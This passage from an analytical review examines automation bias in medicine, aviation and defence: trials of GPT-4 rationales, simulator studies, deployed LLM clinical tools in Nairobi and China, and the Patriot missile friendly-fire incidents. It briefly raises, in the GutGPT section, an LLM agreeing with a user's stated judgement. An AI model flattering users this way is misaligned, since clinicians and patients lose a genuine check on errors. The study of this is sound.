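The improvement must then have come from somewhere else. Part of it came from GPT-4's answers, since LLMs often answer better when asked to reason step by step. In one case, a tumour in a woman's blind eye had spread through her body. The ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first, while the step-by-step output correctly named melanoma of the eye. A radiologist who copied GPT-4's answer would have looked more skilful in the step-by-step group.

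Converting the published acceptance rates into case counts, using the group sizes, gives a rough breakdown of the 7.2 points. About 4.6 points come from the one additional case that GPT-4 got right. About 2.6 come from radiologists accepting a larger share of its correct diagnoses (about 92% compared with 89%), which leaves none of the gain to be explained by radiologists catching more errors. Greater willingness to accept correct advice is still valuable, especially since it did not come with more acceptance of wrong advice, but it is a different benefit from the one Spitzer and colleagues describe.

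Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the quality of GPT-4's advice in two ways, with conflicting results. The step-by-step group kept a significant advantage in a model that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). The advantage disappeared when they included only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, apparently eight of the 20, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the standard output. They reply that this leaves out the cases in which the advice mattered most, which is fair, but the quality of the advice also differed between formats in those cases.

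Another result casts doubt on whether the radiologists checked the steps of GPT-4's reasoning closely. When its diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if the reasoning contained an error. Perhaps they already knew the diagnosis and overlooked the error. Or many of them may have read the conclusion and skimmed the rest.

The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that medical teachers recommend writing down several possible diagnoses, which is supposed to stop doctors from fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor picks from it and stops thinking about what it omits. They cite older research on fault trees (diagrams of everything that might have gone wrong with a machine), in which people failed to notice missing branches. This possibility is worrying for a triage doctor,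 because a list of harmless causes of chest pain might look thorough but leave out a heart attack.

It may not be the whole explanation. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in four, so the two acceptance rates are based on different sets of mistakes. Some of the list's additional mistakes may have been near misses that many radiologists would have made alone. But the gap between 80% and 30% is large, and differences between the cases are very unlikely to explain all of it.

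Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so differences in skill between the groups could also explain some of the results. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for experience and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step reasons over the standard output was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Whether the AI's answer comes first

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer with the photograph. Among the doctors who received rationales, the share who deferred fully to the AI was 19.0 percentage points higher when the answer came with the photograph. Columbia DBMI based its warning that the firewall "has a weak point" on this figure.

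The 19-point difference among the doctors could easily be luck. The 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. The preprint's text includes no significance test for it. Among lay people, the corresponding rise averaged 8.4 points across the formats and was not significant.

The measure is flawed for doctors. Xu and colleagues counted participants as fully deferential if all their correct answers were on images that the AI had got right. This works for lay people, because a lay person who disagrees with a wrong answer about a mole is automatically correct. But a doctor who ignores a wrong diagnosis usually types another wrong one. If her chance of being right is 11.5% per image, then 78% of the time she will be wrong about both of two images that the AI got wrong, and will count as fully deferential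 even though she ignored the AI.

The final accuracy of doctors and lay people did not depend measurably on whether they saw the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. Participants who saw it first then had to reconsider with the answer hidden, a step hospital software would not normally require, and this may have reduced the effect of the order.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that favours the opposite order from the one Xu and colleagues recommend. Suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a view but hardly helped when they came later. Both findings could be true, because early advice has more influence and whether that helps depends on how often the advice is right. Neither trial shows what happens when doctors have too little time to form their own judgement before the advice appears.

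### Why some doctors resisted and others did not

The results appear to show that even radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience made errors by following a sham AI, while wrong advice did not affect family doctors looking at unfamiliar rashes. Expertise can't explain this difference, but how well each group would have done alone helps explain it. The radiologists could read most mammograms correctly, so wrong advice led them to change right answers to wrong ones. The family doctors would have given few right answers anyway, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

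Whether clinicians accept wrong AI advice probably also depends on the kind of mistake. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories differ by degrees, so a radiologist who hesitates between two of them can accept the AI's choice without departing far from their own judgement. A wrong diagnosis in words is often easier to spot. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses in two of the three formats.

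Within a single task, experience seems to protect people. The most experienced readers did best against wrong suggestions in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, and the family doctors deferred less than the students. Specialists may also benefit more from a good explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations (p = 0.013). The gain was modest and uneven, as 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

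The triage doctor is more like the radiologists than the family doctors in these respects. She sees chest pain every day and would usually grade it correctly by herself, so a wrong recommendation can lead her into an error she would not have made alone. Levels 3 and 4 are also adjacent on a scale, like two BI-RADS categories, and a level that is slightly too low may not seem absurd to her.

A more accurate AI makes a persuasive rationale more useful on average, as the lay people's results show. It also makes mistakes rarer, and these trials, like the experiments with crowd workers, provide little evidence about rare mistakes because their AI was wrong in anywhere from one case in six to about one in two. Most of the LLMs date from 2023 or 2024 and made mistakes that current models might not.

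### The missing deadline

Most of these trials gave doctors plenty of time. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and those in Goh and colleagues' trial had an hour for up to six. Spitzer and colleagues set a minimum of ten seconds per case but no maximum, and Xu and colleagues discarded participants who averaged less than ten seconds per image. Rules like these sensibly remove people who aren't trying, but they also remove anyone who accepts the recommendation at a glance, behaviour that a deadline might encourage.

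One trial did impose a short time limit. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through an online panel. Each participant saw 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation drafted by GPT-4, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Ten recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. In one series of cases, participants had unlimited time. In the other, they had 45 seconds to read the case, decide and answer four rating questions before the page moved on.

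This trial falls short of the experiment needed on this subject because its two series contained different patients. Any difference between the series might be due to time pressure or to the cases, and Choudhury and colleagues rightly decline to attribute it to time pressure. The trial also did not compare versions with and without a rationale.

The study does provide separate error rates for a mostly nursing sample, which is useful because nurses do much of the triage in emergency departments. Over both series, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. (The first figure could be as high as 54%, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.) Participants were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to accept a right recommendation as a wrong one. This is the ratio used in the Bayesian test from the theory section, and it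 is higher than in any of Palod and colleagues' lay groups. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, a recommendation that these participants accepted would be right about 87% of the time. They had help staying alert, because after every case they learned whether they had been right and won or lost points for it.

Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation. They trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. So people may sense that something is wrong with a recommendation and still accept it. With more time, some might have investigated their doubts, but the trial can't show this.

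Among these trials, only Rosbach and colleagues varied clinicians' time limit while keeping the task the same, and the AI their pathologists used gave no reasons in words. No trial in this group therefore tested how a deadline affects a doctor reading a rationale. The length of the rationales suggests how difficult this could be. At 240 words a minute, Spitzer and colleagues' standard output takes about 16 seconds to read, while their step-by-step reasons take about 47, most of the triage doctor's minute.

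## Simulators: cockpits, intensive care and military planning

In the vignette trials, clinicians only had to judge the case in front of them. A triage doctor also has a queue, colleagues who interrupt her and patients who may get worse while she reads. Simulators recreate some of these pressures by having trained people respond to an unfolding event in a mock cockpit or beside a mannequin, where researchers can give them dangerous advice without endangering anyone. The older experiments tested professionals under real urgency, but their decision aids gave no fluent explanation. The newer experiments with doctors include some written explanation, but most set no deadline.

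### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had pilots who were used to "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, fly scenarios with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an event of this kind in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The alerting display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

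This behaviour partly makes sense, because ignoring a real fire can destroy the aircraft, whereas an airliner that shuts down a healthy engine can usually fly on the remaining ones. Rejecting a correct warning therefore does far more harm than accepting a false one, which is the reverse of the triage doctor's position with level 4. But this only justifies shutting down the engine when in doubt, and the pilots could have removed most of the doubt by checking the other indicators. That check takes a few seconds and would rarely lead anyone to ignore a real fire, so it is worth making even if a needless shutdown does little harm.

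Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may explain the result better than blind faith in the computer. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume he has missed something. Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking pilots afterwards whether they checked is of little use if they sincerely believe they saw confirming evidence. A doctor who reads that a patient's pulse is normal might likewise come to believe she looked at the monitor, though this is conjecture.

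People can follow an aid's wrong advice even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's flying task estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They also knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet 23% of them followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. A gauge stayed in its danger zone for ten seconds if nobody responded, and throughout the task the students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They had good reason to check the gauges but also had other work to do, so their position was closer to the triage doctor's than to that of someone reviewing a single case in a quiet room.

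### Making pilots accountable

Telling pilots that they would have to answer for what they did had no significant effect on their performance in Mosier and colleagues' cockpit experiment. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

That second finding comes from an analysis after the fact, so it can't show that feeling accountable made pilots check. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experimenters' demands may have added little because professional pilots already answer for their decisions at work. If so, reminding the triage doctor that she is responsible for the final level probably won't help much, since she already knows it.

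In further experiments by the same researchers, automation bias persisted in two-person crews, among both professional pilots and students, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation did. Training students about automation bias did reduce their omission errors. Crews also "remembered" signs of the false engine fire that had never appeared, so a colleague's recollection is not necessarily a safeguard.

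### Displays that describe and displays that command

Pilots flying in icing conditions often have very little evidence to check, whereas the pilots with the false fire warning had good evidence. Ice on the wings or the tailplane (the small wing at the back) can make an aircraft stall, which means the iced surface suddenly loses lift. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and raising the flaps. The right response to one can make the other worse, and near the ground the pilot has only seconds to choose.

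Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what action to take. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

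Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report how often the pilots stalled, with the two displays combined.

| Information from the aid | Stall frequency |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

At 70% reliability, these figures average out to a stall rate of about 39% with an aid, so the pilots would have stalled less often without one. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. At 95%, it would have cut stalls to about 22% if pilots had responded to it in the same way, but they might have followed a better aid even more readily, which would make its remaining mistakes worse. The calculation is rough because the approaches with accurate and inaccurate information may not have been equally difficult.

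Both displays helped pilots when the information was right, but pilots using either one did worse than the unaided group when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

A likely reason is that a command display, as Bragg and colleagues put it, saves the crew the step from diagnosis to action. Taking that step gives pilots a chance to notice that the proposed action doesn't fit what the aircraft is doing. A status display leaves the step to them, but "ice on the tailplane" is already the machine's diagnosis rather than raw evidence, and pilots can't easily verify it. In a survey with 386 replies from regional airline pilots, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but they can't see the tailplane from the cockpit.

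Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command may be better when pilots must respond at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. That advice is sensible for easy cases, but it doesn't settle cases that are both urgent and potentially fatal, such as a stall close to the ground or a possible heart attack in a crowded emergency department. The choice then depends on how accurate the aid is in similar cases and how well the operator would do without it.

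The triage software's paragraph both describes the patient and proposes level 4, so it combines the two kinds of display. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study never saw such a combination. It would probably affect the doctor more like a command, because the doctor no longer has to work out the action from the facts.

 

A newer experiment with doctors points the other way. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who always followed the AI would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who received less prescriptive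 advice. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

The two results are compatible if the danger of a command depends on what the operator can do with it. A physician can recognise an odd treatment plan and improve it, whereas a pilot in a stall can't partly follow an instruction to pull up. The triage doctor falls somewhere in between, because she knows a lot about chest pain but has a minute to choose a single triage level.

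### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

Researchers at Imperial College London studied how AI recommendations, with and without explanations, affected doctors' prescriptions for sepsis. Patients with sepsis often need fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors disagree about the right doses. The researchers began with written cases on a computer in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for 16 patients. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most. The AI was trained on hospital records and was not an LLM.

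The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it. For vasopressors, the average shift was the same with and without it. These shifts are absolute differences from what doctors prescribed without advice, so they include some ordinary disagreement between doctors. The explanation therefore made no measurable difference to the AI's influence, and doctors' ratings of its usefulness didn't predict how closely they followed the advice. Some doctors commented that the listed factors made little physiological sense. The doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case, not much more than the triage doctor has, but they set their own pace.

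The team then moved to a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six patients there. The doctors chose their own doses before seeing the AI's, then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had invented all the AI's recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous. Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation, including a sentence on how much better the AI rated its choice than the alternatives. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked.

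| | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors who would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors who wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average gaze fixations on the AI's screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average gaze fixations on explanations | 75 | 94 |

In the study by Festor and colleagues, doctors rejected 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The study's summary gives a more flattering 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, whom the 29% excludes.

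These doctors still did well, letting through 71% of safe recommendations and 17% of unsafe ones. That is a ratio of about 4.2, compared with 1.7 for the mostly nursing sample in Choudhury and colleagues' vignette trial. The experiment made the task easier because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, the doctors had already settled on their own doses, and they had no deadline. Those in the eye-tracking analysis took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

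They also stopped many good recommendations. If the AI were right 95% of the time, at the same rates they would stop about 28 safe recommendations in every 100 cases to catch four of the five unsafe ones. That trade-off may be acceptable in intensive care, where a doctor who stops the AI's dose can give her own. It would be a bad one if the AI's doses were usually much better than hers.

The doctors probably saved the patients by noticing that the dose was extreme, rather than by reading the explanations. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, but this is weak evidence because, with 19 doctors, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was chance.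 More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the AI recommended a safe dose or a dangerous one, so reading them closely could hardly have exposed the error. Level 4 for a man with chest pain would be harder to catch than the unsafe doses because it doesn't look extreme.

In this experiment, the nurse provided the nearest thing to a persuasive rationale. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, she had three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to accept it. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed the dangerous dose. This is encouraging, but the doctors had already examined the patient, chosen a dose and stated their decision before she argued. People may resist a rationale less when they receive it with the recommendation.

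### A chatbot beside the patient

In a randomised trial at Yale, 15 resident physicians and 16 medical students worked in 12 small teams on a simulated emergency (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support*). The patient was a mannequin with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, and a specialist spoke for it through a speaker. All the teams had a dashboard that predicted the patient's risk. Some also had GutGPT, an LLM chatbot that answered questions about the prediction and the treatment guidelines. GutGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, according to *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023).

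In three scenarios, the teams decided whether to admit the patient, observe him or send him home, and in two others they managed his treatment. The most senior member used the computer while the others examined the mannequin and gathered information, so the person reading the chatbot's answers also had colleagues to talk to and a patient to attend to.

Rajashekar and colleagues found that the chatbot made the system easier to use and that answers with citations increased trust. Participants described it as a team member that could confirm their first impressions and help with borderline decisions. One user typed "I think this pt should be discharge do you agree?", while another asked "should i admit this patient". The first had formed a judgement before asking, as in a human-first design, but had also revealed it to the chatbot. A model that tends to agree with its users would be a poor check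 on that judgement.

None of this shows whether the chatbot helped anyone catch a mistake, because the researchers collected interviews, surveys and chat logs but did not compare how often the teams accepted right and wrong advice. In Chan and colleagues' preliminary results from 55 participants, trust rose both with the chatbot and with the dashboard alone, but the sample was too small for statistical tests. The researchers calculated that they needed 85 people in each group to measure even the effect on attitudes.

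### Workload and rare mistakes

Military planners, like emergency doctors, have to fit each decision around other work. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), from MIT, describes an experiment on planning missile strikes. Its main hypothesis was that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra workload.

On this account, a deadline matters partly because the operator has other tasks to finish before it. Participants in Rice and colleagues' study depended more on their aid under time pressure in a simulated drone task, but other laboratory experiments found no such increase. Simulators can help explain the difference because researchers can add or remove other tasks while keeping the deadline fixed.

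Simulators are much less suited to studying rare mistakes. GutGPT's risk model, at its recommended setting, identifies 99% of the patients who will need hospital treatment or die within a month, so it would wrongly label about one such patient in 100 as very low risk. A team that sees three patients will almost certainly not see that error unless the researchers plant it. Planting errors makes them common, which can keep people unusually alert, as in the laboratory experiments. In the icing study, 30% of the information was wrong, and in the mock ward, a third of the recommendations were unsafe.

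Studies with realistic error rates would take thousands of hours of simulator time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rationale raises overreliance from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 380 wrong recommendations with the rationale and as many without it. If the machine is wrong once in 50 cases, that means roughly 38,000 simulated patients, or nearly 3,500 hours at 5.4 minutes each.

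An hour in a simulator also cannot reproduce the habits that operators form over months with a machine that is nearly always right. Festor and colleagues made sure that the first recommendation each doctor received was safe, to establish some trust in the AI, but this was one good recommendation in place of the hundreds that operators would see in practice.

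## Deployed systems: field trials, usage records and accident reports

Studies of deployed systems can capture habits that simulator studies miss, and the mistakes they record affect real people. But wrong recommendations are harder to identify, because no researcher planted them and someone has to review the cases afterwards. Live tests are also scarce in emergency medicine. The 2026 review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* included 20 studies, of which only eight evaluated AI tools in live or prospective emergency department settings.

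### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether a speech-analysis model could help. In 2018 and 2019, the model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

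The dispatchers in this trial were nurses and paramedics working under real time pressure. However, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain how it reached its predictions.

| Confirmed cardiac arrests that the model detected | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
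| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The alerts made no significant difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised or how quickly. After an alert, dispatchers took only slightly longer to recognise an arrest if the alert was hidden from them. Yet over all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

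Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and that a sensitive model is no use if staff lack confidence in it. The dispatchers had some reason for doubt, because only 17.8% of the alerts were right.

Even so, following every alert might have been the better policy. Across both groups, it would have caught 54 arrests that the dispatchers missed. It would also have required 1,519 additional full emergency responses, or about 28 for each arrest, and increased the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. (Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts came during calls that received the full response anyway.) Whether recognising one more cardiac arrest justifies 28 unnecessary responses depends on how many ambulances a city has to spare, but many people would probably say it does. If it does, the dispatchers' scepticism was a mistake, though an understandable one.

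The trial also had little chance of showing a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so perfect compliance would have added only 9.5 points. The observed gain of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points, most of the possible improvement.

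A short explanation with each alert might have helped. If the alert had included the caller's description of gasping, the dispatcher could have checked it with one question. But four out of five alerts were false, and a fluent explanation might have made those harder to dismiss.

### Referral reports that specialists read in 15 seconds

A trial in two busy Chinese hospitals came closer to combining a written rationale, professional users and time pressure. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to talk to a chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, talk to it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. The chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, took each patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist that included preliminary diagnoses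 and suggested tests and treatments.

The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, long enough to read about 60 words. Consultations averaged 4.4 minutes without the chatbot and 3.1 minutes with it.

Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias by training a program to distinguish notes that specialists wrote after reading a chatbot report from notes they wrote without one. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of assisted notes it found with the share of its "assisted" labels that were correct, was 0.57. About two-thirds of the 876 notes were assisted, so labelling them by coin toss would also score about 0.57. Tao and colleagues call the program's score "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

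The test is too indirect to support that conclusion. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot writes a note that looks like any other, and the program could detect the error only if it had the correct diagnosis. The absence of the chatbot's wording is also unsurprising, because the specialists read the reports on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying the text into their notes.

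Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists, or at least could have. When a specialist recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for making decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature. Such high agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that the specialists deferred to it, or both. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to identify the chatbot's wrong diagnoses and count how many the specialists accepted.

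### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced the most detailed evidence on LLM advice in daily use. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship and see patients without a doctor present. Penda's AI Consult tool sends their notes to GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important part of them, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears on top of the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The LLM supplies a rationale and a suggested action with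 each colour. This is a human-first design, because the clinician writes down a decision before the advice arrives.

Penda's staff made several changes to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many. Early versions raised too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but clinicians would have had to change how they documented histories too drastically to record them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In testing, acknowledging one alert could trigger the next check before the clinician had finished writing, which produced a run of useless alerts. Clinicians also found it awkward to change the plan when advice arrived after they had explained the treatment to the patient. Penda therefore chose a fast model over slower reasoning models that might have given better advice, and reduced the average wait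 to under three seconds.

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two doctors who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

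At first, however, clinicians mostly carried on as before. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts but did not show them. Managers then coached staff and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. With the coaching and the faster software, the rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

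That target is risky because a clinician can lower the rate by accepting every red alert, right or wrong. It seems to have done good here because the alerts were informative. Reviewers found an error in 46% of the diagnoses that clinicians left with a red alert, 35% of those with a yellow one and 21% of those with a green tick. But a clinician in a hurry could easily stop thinking after seeing a green tick and miss the errors in that 21%.

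The later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did not include the coaching. It followed about 9,700 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics gave an estimated benefit from the tool, but one that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

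Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and followed none of it in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. Only 82 alerts had not been rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to alerts that had.

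Penda's main problem was therefore underreliance, even though its clinicians were given written reasons. The experts had read the same reasons, which may have made them judge clinicians who disagreed more harshly. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes, so these clinicians had much more time than the triage doctor. They had also committed to a decision before the advice appeared, and in the experiments with separate time limits, people tended to keep their first answers.

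Staff may also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians' use of an LLM declined steadily over four weeks during a pilot in a large emergency department. When use declines, later usage records cover only the remaining enthusiasts, who may be more inclined to accept the tool's recommendations.

### Why a high override rate is no proof of scrutiny

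Hospitals can point to how often staff reject the computer's advice as evidence that staff still think for themselves. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

But people can reject alerts as thoughtlessly as they accept them. Suppose 18 of every 100 alerts are right, as in Copenhagen. A clinician who checks every alert and makes no mistakes overrides the 82 wrong ones. Another who dismisses 82 at random, without reading any, loses about 15 of the 18 correct alerts, yet the hospital's records would show the same override rate for both. The time each clinician spent on an alert wouldn't reliably show whether they had judged it properly either, since an expert can properly dismiss a familiar false alarm in a second.

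Alert fatigue also isn't evidence that doctors would resist a recommendation like the triage software's. Clinicians usually clear an alert by dismissing it, so tiredness leads to underreliance. The triage doctor has to accept or change a proposed level before she can move on, and accepting is quicker, so the same tiredness would lead to overreliance.

Records are more useful when someone establishes which recommendations were wrong. Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a computer's diagnosis beside the trace. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of cases in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Because the study included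 only wrong diagnoses, the acceptance rate measures overreliance. The computer gave no explanation for its diagnosis, and clinicians could see the trace that contradicted it.

Penda's records allow a similar count for written LLM advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o, which replied with several paragraphs. The reviewers judged that 115 of the replies contained harmful recommendations. In 67 of these cases (58%), the recommendation appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a risky plan safer.

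The difference between 58% and 22% may reflect inertia more than persuasion. A later audit of the most serious cases found that the LLM had mostly failed to object to something the clinician had already written, such as a wrong treatment, rather than proposing a new harmful action. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all visits. If clinicians never changed their notes, and every harmful reply endorsed an existing mistake, all the harmful advice would appear in the final notes and none of the helpful advice would.

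Inertia doesn't explain every case, since one clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Follow-up reviews found that nobody came to harm in any of the 115 cases. An LLM that endorses a clinician's mistake in several well-written paragraphs may still do damage by leading her to stop searching when she might otherwise have continued. To test this, researchers would need to know how often clinicians correct the same mistakes without the LLM, and this review had no such comparison group.

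### Missiles, airliners and false warnings

The best-known examples of people trusting a machine too much when they have to decide quickly are military accidents. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry reconstructed what happened.

The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around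 them. They believed the missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been mistaken for a missile, and the pilot died.

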